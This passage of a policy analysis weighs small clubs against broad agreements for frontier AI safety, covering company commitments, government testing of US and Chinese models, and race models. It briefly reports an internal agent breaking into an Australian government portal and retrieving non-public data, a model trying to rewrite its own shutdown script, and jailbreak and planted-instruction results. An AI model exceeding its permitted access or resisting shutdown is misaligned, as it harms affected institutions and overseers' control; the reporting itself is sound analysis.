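The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known case for starting with a small, committed group and enlarging it later. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their model with eleven states that pollute a shared body of water. Each state has a preferred level of pollution, and members set one shared level by simple majority vote, so the member with the middle preference decides. If all eleven join, they adopt the level preferred by the sixth-cleanest state. If only the five cleanest join, they adopt the level preferred by the third-cleanest, which is stricter. The smaller group can admit the other states once they come to want less pollution.

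A stricter rule can leave more pollution if it covers fewer states. Suppose, using invented figures, that the eleven states prefer pollution levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11, for a total of 66, and that any agreed level is a ceiling. The club of five adopts a ceiling of 3, which cuts the total to 63. An agreement among all eleven adopts a ceiling of 6, which cuts the total to 51. The club's ceiling is half as high, but it cuts pollution by only a fifth as much because the heaviest polluters are outside the club. A defender of clubs would reply that those states would never accept a ceiling of 6, and in international politics they can refuse.

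Gilligan's objection is that the trade-off depends on having one rule for everybody. Many agreements do not. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for instance, left different countries with different levels of ozone-depleting substances. Gilligan's own model has no data sample. A state proposes a list of members and a separate policy for each, and the proposal passes only if everyone on the list accepts. Each state wants some pollution of its own but none from anyone else. If *x*ᵢ is the pollution of state *i* and *z*ᵢ is its preferred level, a simple version of its payoff is

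*u*ᵢ = −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² − (the sum of *x*ⱼ² over all the other states).

If a state that prefers a level of 10 cuts its pollution to 9, it loses 1 and every other state gains 19. Even a reluctant state can therefore make a small cut in exchange for cuts elsewhere, and the other states don't have to relax their targets to bring it in. Gilligan concludes that excluding reluctant states gives up their cuts without making anyone else's deeper. The result doesn't guarantee that these states will join, because they also benefit from other countries' cuts if they stay outside.

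The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. By Gilligan's reasoning, a cautious company can adopt strict thresholds whether or not a less cautious one has signed, so leaving out a Chinese developer would not have deepened the commitments. A common rule, such as mandatory testing before every release, is closer to the vote on a single level of pollution, where the least willing party has much more influence over what the others can agree on.

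Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off between depth and participation on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They examined how features such as numerical targets, monitoring or financial help related to the number of countries that had ratified each one by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open. Treaties with specific targets had about 30 per cent fewer ratifications. Monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. General technical or financial assistance raised the number by 79 per cent.

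The finding on monitoring would be encouraging if it applied to AI, because a safety agreement without checks is worth little. But Bernauer and colleagues could record only whether a treaty had monitoring and enforcement, not how strong they were, and they accept that many provisions may be nominal. Governments that willingly report their own emissions might still refuse to let foreign inspectors examine an unreleased model. The study also counts every ratification equally, so it doesn't show how often the missing country was the important one.

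An agreement that starts small may also weaken as more members join. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) studied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization. They used a gravity model, a standard method for explaining trade between pairs of countries, to estimate how much more two members traded because both belonged. The effect was largest when each organisation had the fewest members, and it eventually became statistically insignificant as more joined.

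Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making, which let every new member block further agreements. Under the GATT, even the losing side in a dispute could block the ruling against it. If Bearce and colleagues are right, a club that plans to admit rivals later should settle its voting rules first. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups make shallower first agreements, but they expect no such problem in follow-up agreements.

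The evidence on AI itself is mostly expert opinion. Kerry and colleagues argue that like-minded alliances are best placed for deep cooperation and that wider groups will find less common ground. Their argument is plausible for national security, where the United States would not share sensitive test results with China. The public texts support it less well. The companies that signed in Seoul, some of them Chinese, promised in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The Hiroshima code contains nothing as strict.

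### What the signatories did afterwards

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. In March 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found that twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then had published frameworks. The twelve included all five American developers compared here, but not Zhipu or Mistral.

The count includes some doubtful cases. xAI, for example, had published only a draft for the Paris summit and didn't finish it until August. The count also doesn't measure quality. In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.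 The criteria go well beyond the Seoul text, so a company with a low score may still have kept its promise, but the results suggest that a company could do so without doing very much.

A framework is also only a plan, and outsiders struggle to check whether a company follows it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published a first safety report about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it had honoured them and had given the model to outside testers. The dispute was hard to settle because the commitments require companies to be open about testing but set no deadline for publishing the results.

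In 2023 the White House obtained similar voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as outside testing and security, and these have been audited more directly. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping these commitments, and the average score was a little over half. The average was only 17 per cent for protecting a model's trained parameters from theft. That figure probably understates what companies do, because they have good reasons to keep security measures secret, but a government that relied on public evidence could not have told whether measures were missing or just undisclosed.

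The reports under the Hiroshima code have the same limitation. The OECD does not audit the answers to its questionnaire, which has seven sections on subjects such as how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems and handles incidents. The OECD's first analysis, in September 2025, found that large technology companies tended to describe more advanced practices, and that tools for marking AI-generated content were mostly at an early stage.

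Organisations describe their methods in their own words, so a reader can learn whether a company says it tests for dangerous capabilities but often can't compare its results with another company's. The reports also have no baseline from before the code. A company that describes an elaborate testing programme in 2025 may have built it because of the code or may already have had it.

### What the Network's joint tests found

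The Network's members have done practical work as well as made promises. For their first exercise, in November 2024, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. They found that small differences in how a team ran a test could change the result. This matters if countries are ever to accept one another's tests, which The Future Society hoped the Network would make possible.

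The second exercise, published in June 2025, covered ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy and tried them on two open-weight models. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. Automated graders sometimes disagreed with human reviewers, so a developer that relies on automated grading alone may misjudge how safe its model is outside English.

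A month later, members published a third exercise on AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025). The department lists every member of the Network except Kenya among those who met in Vancouver to discuss the work. The testers used both open and closed models but focused on how to run such tests rather than on how dangerous the models were.

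Three exercises in fourteen months is quick for an international body, and the findings on method are useful to anyone who tests models. But the Network cannot make developers act on the results, and none of the exercises was a joint decision on whether a new frontier model was safe enough to release. The members showed that a small group can do technical work quickly, a smaller achievement than agreeing on a strict norm.

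### Whether the texts asked for anything new

All this fits a rival explanation, that the AI texts were agreed quickly because companies were already doing what the texts called for. In 1996, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom similarly suggested that states may comply with most treaties because most require little that states would not have done anyway.

The dates partly support this. Anthropic published a framework for severe risks in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. Seven American companies had also accepted the White House pledges on testing and security three months before the G7 published its code. Signing in Seoul or supporting the Hiroshima code therefore required little change from these companies.

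But nine of the twelve companies in METR's count had no such framework before Seoul. Meta published one a week before the Paris summit and xAI released its draft as the summit opened, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. The prospect of European regulation may have contributed too. The club probably spread a practice from three careful companies to others, in a form loose enough that no company had to change much.

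A loose norm can still be worth having if legislators later make it compulsory, as California's did. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, notes that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The largest developers must now publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027 and has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

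The European case is less clear. EU negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the companies' commitments can't have been the source of its duty to manage serious risks. The commitments may have influenced how companies carry out that duty. The Act required officials to consider international approaches when helping to draw up a code of practice, and the code that followed in July 2025 requires each signatory to write a safety and security framework. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI accepted only its safety and security chapter, but the Act binds both in the European market.

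California turned the pledges made in Seoul into law about sixteen months later. This depended on the legislature's authority over the developers, and most American developers have their headquarters in the state. The G7 and the Network did not have to agree on anything stricter. No member of either club has comparable authority over DeepSeek or Moonshot.

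## What members learn and miss about dangerous capabilities

Government testers in the United States and Britain have examined models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, although neither country has authority over these companies. The testers could do this because the companies sell access to their models and usually publish the weights. Members of a club can therefore learn a good deal about a developer they have left out, but they can also remain unaware of what a developer inside the club is doing, as Australia's government discovered in September 2026.

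### How governments find out

A government can learn of a dangerous capability in at least six ways.

| Channel | What it can reveal | Whose cooperation it takes | Is membership necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | What a model can do before the public has it, with its safeguards off | The developer's | No, but it may make consent likelier |
| Tests of released open-weight models | What a published model can do | Nobody's | No |
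| Published research | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | The developer's | No |
| Incident reports | What has gone wrong in training or use | The developer's or the victim's, unless a law compels them | No, though members can agree to share reports |
| Whistleblowers | Conduct that the developer hides | One employee's | No |
| Intelligence | Unreleased models, plans and security failures | Nobody's, unless an ally collected it | No, since allies share it through other arrangements |

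None of the six formally requires club membership. A company that lets Britain test its models before release could do the same for a country outside the Network. Membership helps indirectly. Officials who already work together can split up a test or compare results, and a company may find it easier to trust an institute that its own government works with.

Some channels, such as whistleblowing, tell members little about developers outside the club. California's 2025 act protects certain employees who report dangers at the largest developers, but no member of the Network could offer much protection to an engineer in China who did the same.

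A government can also test a closed model through the service the developer sells to the public. It then gets the same access as any customer, with the developer's filters on, and the developer can close its account.

### What testing by consent yields

The most revealing tests so far needed the developer's help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the results of one. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. The designers of earlier ranges planted a weak path for models to find. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report on the same tests, Zero Energy had no planted path, and security specialists had reviewed its design.

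*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had spent five months building the cyber range, and its chief executive said he had expected it to last much longer.

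An ordinary customer could not have run this test. AISI had access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before launch, and OpenAI let it test the model with the cyber safeguards off. The result therefore shows what someone who stole the model might do with it, or what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

It also gave outsiders a check on OpenAI's assessment of its own product. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, its highest category, which includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. AISI said its results supported the rating for both models.

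In the test, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. AISI had no power to delay the launch and published the results after it.

Developers can also withdraw their consent. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted model with relaxed safeguards, on 1 September 2026. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company did not submit the model to AISI, though it gave access to similar American organisations. AISI had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. One critic in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* concluded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". The article also noted that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so one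 refusal may not amount to a policy. Still, Britain could not require Anthropic to provide access, even though it coordinates the Network.

### What CAISI learned about Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's testing centre and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has tested a series of Chinese models without any agreement with their developers.

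NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first major results in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

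Anyone with enough computing power can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat these tests, which limits how far a government could distort the results. Sceptics might suspect distortion because the US commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", and the centre's instructions refer to "adversary AI". Outsiders would have more trouble checking the American models' scores, because in its later reports CAISI measured those models' capabilities with some safeguards disabled, which only the developers could arrange.

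The most detailed of these later reports is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
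|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: build attacks on flaws in browser software | 21.4 | Not tested | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fix faults in public software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

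ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones that the model reaches, ranging from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

The Chinese and American models score almost the same on the science questions but differ widely on hacking and on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Developers can prepare for a public benchmark, or its answers can end up in the training data. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private software benchmark CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. A club that excluded Z.ai and relied on its published research would have overestimated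 the model. CAISI corrected the error by testing the model without Z.ai's help.

CAISI also estimates how far behind each developer is. It uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the weaker model has an even chance, the stronger one will succeed about ten times in eleven. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its cyber skills matched those of a model Anthropic had released four months earlier.

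Estimates of the gap depend on who makes them and what they measure. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek's main model of 2026 eight months behind the US frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. AISI measured only the cyber skills of open-weight models. It found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautioned that the figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps by closed ones.

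Despite these disagreements, the estimates are useful for defence. If an American model can do something dangerous today, members can reasonably expect a downloadable model to have the same skill in well under a year.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so even perfect scores on these tests would have provided limited reassurance.

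In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, before its weights were public. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report gives GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent, so a difference of a few points may mean little. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code, while the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

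The testers also ran K3 on The Last Ones, an easier cyber range than Zero Energy. It simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber skill on ExploitBench alone. Even so, two members of the Network had roughly estimated the abilities of an outside developer's model within a week of its launch and before anyone could download it.

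### What these tests miss

Outsiders who test a released model learn little about the models its developer has not released. Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while selected security firms examined it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay was short and welcome for safety reasons, but a foreign government that depends on published weights learns about such a model later than the developer's chosen partners do.

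DeepSeek may permanently withhold the weights of some models. On 3 December 2026 it published a risk policy that requires one approval to offer a model online and another to release it for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before deciding, the company will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models. If the policy works as intended, the models that foreign testers most want to examine will be the least likely to become available for download. A safety club should want developers outside it to be cautious, but this caution would deprive its members of some of their best information.

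These tests also cannot reveal how a developer uses its models internally. A company may let an agent without safeguards run experiments or write code for months before releasing anything, and an accident during that work could harm people elsewhere.

Safety practices are just as hard to see from outside. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI had only its own tests and what Z.ai had published, which included no results on cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI could measure all three itself, but it could not find out whether Z.ai had tested for them before release, how well Z.ai protects unreleased weights, or who at the company can stop a launch.

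Behaviour can also depend on who runs the model. Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, found in November 2026 that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them, ChinaTechNews reports. CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers and warns that the developers' hosted versions might give different results, especially on security. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes a stronger claim, that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Its report has a classified annex, so the public can't judge how much of the evidence came from intelligence.

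China's government could narrow access further. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought stricter rules on open-weight models might be imminent. On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but as drafted they would change little for foreign testers. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public, does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. CAISI could keep the weights it has and still use a hosted model as a customer.

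Access to future weights is less certain, because even a simple licence requirement lets officials delay or refuse it. For now, DeepSeek's own policy seems more likely than the draft controls to prevent foreign testers from getting a particular model.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia is a founding member of the Network, and OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments, but this did little to help the Australian government when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its websites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents a minister tabled in parliament.

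On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run its own commands on the portal's server and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

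OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address the public uses to report security flaws, and nobody noticed it until the next afternoon. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

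OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took almost eight weeks to identify the incident and another four to tell anyone in Australia. The government caused the last nine days of delay, which suggests that a body set up to understand AI risks had no quick link to the agency that received the warning.

The Network could hardly have prevented this, because its members have no agreement requiring companies to report incidents to the countries affected. A legal duty to report would have helped Australia more than its membership in the Network did, and so would a standing arrangement with OpenAI that named a person to call. Neither requires a club, nor does a direct channel between Washington and Beijing for incidents. If the agent had belonged to a Chinese developer, Australia would have had even less reason to expect the company to notify it.

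### Which governments could test Mythos

Access to Claude Mythos Preview was just as uneven. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and restricted it because of its hacking ability. The first organisations to receive it were mostly American companies, which were meant to use it to find and fix flaws in their software.

The US and British governments could both test the model. CAISI, the US body, tested it with its safeguards switched off for the comparison with GLM-5.2. AISI, the British body, tested it in April on The Last Ones, a 32-step range. It was the first model to complete the range, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

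The European Commission, also a founding member of the Network, could not get access to Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported in April that European authorities had almost no view of the system while Britain was already testing it. A Commission spokesperson later said that the Commission had tried for weeks to get access without success, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model with the Commission's AI Office. The Commission's membership of the Network can't explain why the two American companies treated it differently.

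The Canadian government gained access later, through its national cyber security agency, when Anthropic expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* reports that the new participants came from more than 15 countries. The expansion may have reached other members of the Network, but access for a company in Tokyo or Seoul would not let the Japanese or South Korean government run its own tests.

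The host government can also intervene. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It has since released newer versions of both. The order applied to foreigners in general, including citizens of the Network's other members, so those members depend on the goodwill of the US government as well as the developer.

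### When inspection gives too much away

There is reason to doubt that inviting China would open Chinese laboratories to inspection, though critics of exclusion might still argue that it would. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to stop building weapons against each other, even though doing so would usually save them money, because of a problem with monitoring. An inspector has to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but whatever the inspector sees may also help a rival attack that state or catch up with it.

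An agreement is possible only if a state can allow enough transparency to convince its rival that it is complying, without endangering itself. Coe and Vaynman find that this condition failed in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and for much of the Cold War. For example, Saddam Hussein had reason to fear that inspectors looking for banned weapons would also identify targets for bombing.

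Frontier AI looks like a bad case by this standard. To check that a developer has tested a model honestly, an inspector might need the unreleased model itself, with its safeguards off. Giving Chinese inspectors GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would have given them a capable hacking tool as well as a way to check OpenAI's testing. Records of how a company trained a model would also show a competitor how to train one.

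So China's absence from the Network may explain little of what its members don't know about unreleased Chinese models. If Beijing had joined in 2024, DeepSeek would still have had strong reasons to keep its best model from American testers, and OpenAI would have had the same reasons to keep its best model from Chinese testers. A club of allies avoids part of the problem because *b* is higher among them, though the dispute over Mythos shows that *b* is limited even there.

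Rivals could try to lower *a* instead. A developer might run an agreed test in front of foreign observers and show them only the result, or report an incident without describing the model involved. The observers would learn less, and they would have to trust that the developer had not swapped in a weaker model for the test.

### Whether knowledge makes a race more dangerous

The argument so far rests on the assumption that members are safer when they know more about a rival. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman challenged that assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

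Each team *i* has a capability *c*ᵢ and chooses a level of safety *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*ᵢ, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. The full model varies the number of teams and how much they dislike losing to one another. In the simplest case, there are two teams, and each considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

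Suppose first that both teams know both capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by *d*. The team behind will give up all its safety if it has to, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its own safety level to *d* or less, up to the maximum of 1. With a large lead, it can be perfectly careful. If the two are level, neither can take any precautions without falling behind, and disaster is almost certain.

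Now suppose that each team knows only its own capability, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum *m*. Each team then chooses a safety level of half its capability, again up to 1. If the teams don't even know their own capability, both choose *m*/2, or 1 if that is lower. The average chance of disaster is as follows.

| What the teams know | Capability ranges from 0 to 4 | Capability ranges from 0 to 1 |
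|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 8% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 23% | 67% |

In the first column, everyone is safer when teams don't know who is ahead. A team without that knowledge gains too little from cutting corners on safety, because the gap is probably too large for this to change who wins. Once two teams learn that they are nearly level, they know that a small cut can decide the race. In the second column, knowing a rival's progress makes no difference on average, because it makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer by the same amount. So even in this model, the harm from knowing a rival's progress depends on how much differences in capability affect the race compared with cutting corners on safety.

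In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed one of the model's strongest assumptions, that the team that is ahead always wins. They vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of victory, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When capabilities are revealed, teams that discover they are close take more risks, while teams that discover they are far apart take fewer. Which effect is larger depends partly on decisiveness, so the earlier warning about information holds only in some races.

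Nobody knows how decisive the race for advanced AI is. Both models also concern knowledge of a rival's capability, not shared safety methods or incident reports, which can make caution easier or show where it is lacking.

If the models are roughly right, CAISI's comparisons with China could calm American developers as long as they show a lead of several months, but less so as the gap closes. The American developers are much closer to one another in capability than to their Chinese rivals. When AISI announced that OpenAI's newest models had beaten its hardest test, Anthropic and Google learned about a closer competitor than DeepSeek. Under both models, that kind of news is more likely to tempt a developer to cut corners.

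## How developers outside a club affect the restraint of those inside

A developer that tests a model for an extra month, or keeps it from most customers because of what it can do, loses revenue and some of its lead. A competitor outside the club can take that revenue and narrow the lead. This displacement is the main reason to suspect that a club could leave everyone worse off than no club at all.

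Customers can switch to an outsider whose models are cheaper, refuse fewer requests or come out sooner. Researchers can move to an outsider that will let them build what their employer has put on hold. Members can also relax their own rules when they see an outsider gaining on them or expect it to, which weakens the club's restraint even if no customers or researchers leave.

### Five developers, one of them outside

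As an invented example, suppose five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. If four of the developers form a club and each halves its own risk, that chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.98, or about 5.9 per cent.

If the fifth developer takes some of the club members' customers, speeds up and doubles its risk to 4 per cent, the total rises to about 7.8 per cent, which undoes about half of the club's risk reduction. The outsider's risk would have to reach about 5.9 per cent, nearly three times its starting level, to undo all of it.

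| Situation | Members' risk | Outsider's risk | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No club | 2% each | 2% | 9.6% |
| Club of four | 1% each | 2% | 5.9% |
| The outsider speeds up | 1% each | 4% | 7.8% |
| The club's gain vanishes | 1% each | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| One member gives up its restraint | 1% for three, 2% for one | 2% | 6.8% |
| Both happen | 1% for three, 2% for one | 4% | 8.7% |

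When a club reduces risk less, a smaller increase in the outsider's risk can cancel the gain. If the four members cut their risk by only a tenth, to 1.8 per cent each, the gain vanishes when the outsider's risk reaches about 2.8 per cent. But a less demanding rule also burdens members less, so it gives the outsider less of an advantage.

The example assumes that all five developers are equally capable, that any catastrophe would be equally bad and, more importantly, that the developers' failures are independent. If all five used the same flawed training method and would fail together or not at all, the chance of a catastrophe would equal that of the riskiest developer. The club's efforts would then not lower that chance as long as the outsider stayed at 2 per cent, as under the weakest-link rule.

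It also assumes that the outsider speeds up *because of* the club. If the outsider would have doubled its risk anyway, the total without a club would be about 11.5 per cent, and the club lowers it to 7.8 per cent. Critics therefore have to show that the members' restraint caused outsiders to gain customers or build dangerous models, not just that outsiders are doing so.

### How close the outsiders are

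An outsider can take a member's customers only if its models are good enough for them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of capability. By that index, American companies built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That estimate compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, so it doesn't show that Chinese developers have made up three months. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, but a small difference in scores can still represent several months of work.

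The closest thing to a real test of displacement is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to chosen organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that these organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within about five months of the restriction, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete cyberattacks on its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

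Z.ai, an outsider, therefore ended the period in which Anthropic's restraint kept most people from having this ability. But Z.ai would presumably have built GLM-5.3 whatever Anthropic did with Mythos. If Anthropic had sold Mythos freely, attackers could have had a similar tool in April, before defenders had begun looking for the flaws. Anthropic has an interest in promoting this account, and finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody fixes it. Still, the five-month head start was a real benefit that Z.ai's later release didn't undo.

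Estimates of the lead in cyber skills differ by a month or two. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China concluded in a joint report that, with the arrival of GLM-5.3, Americans could no longer assume a safe six-month lead. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, which would be slightly before Mythos. The difference could matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to hold back one model for half a year, though it would hardly matter to a club that needed years.

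The committee also describes harm to South Korea, a founding member of the Network. In late September and early October 2026, several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions were breached within days of each other. According to public reports cited by the committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The Network has no control over DeepSeek, and stricter safeguards at American companies would not have stopped an attacker who did not use their models.

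### Why American companies use Chinese models

The same congressional inquiry produced the most detailed evidence on customers, examining Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

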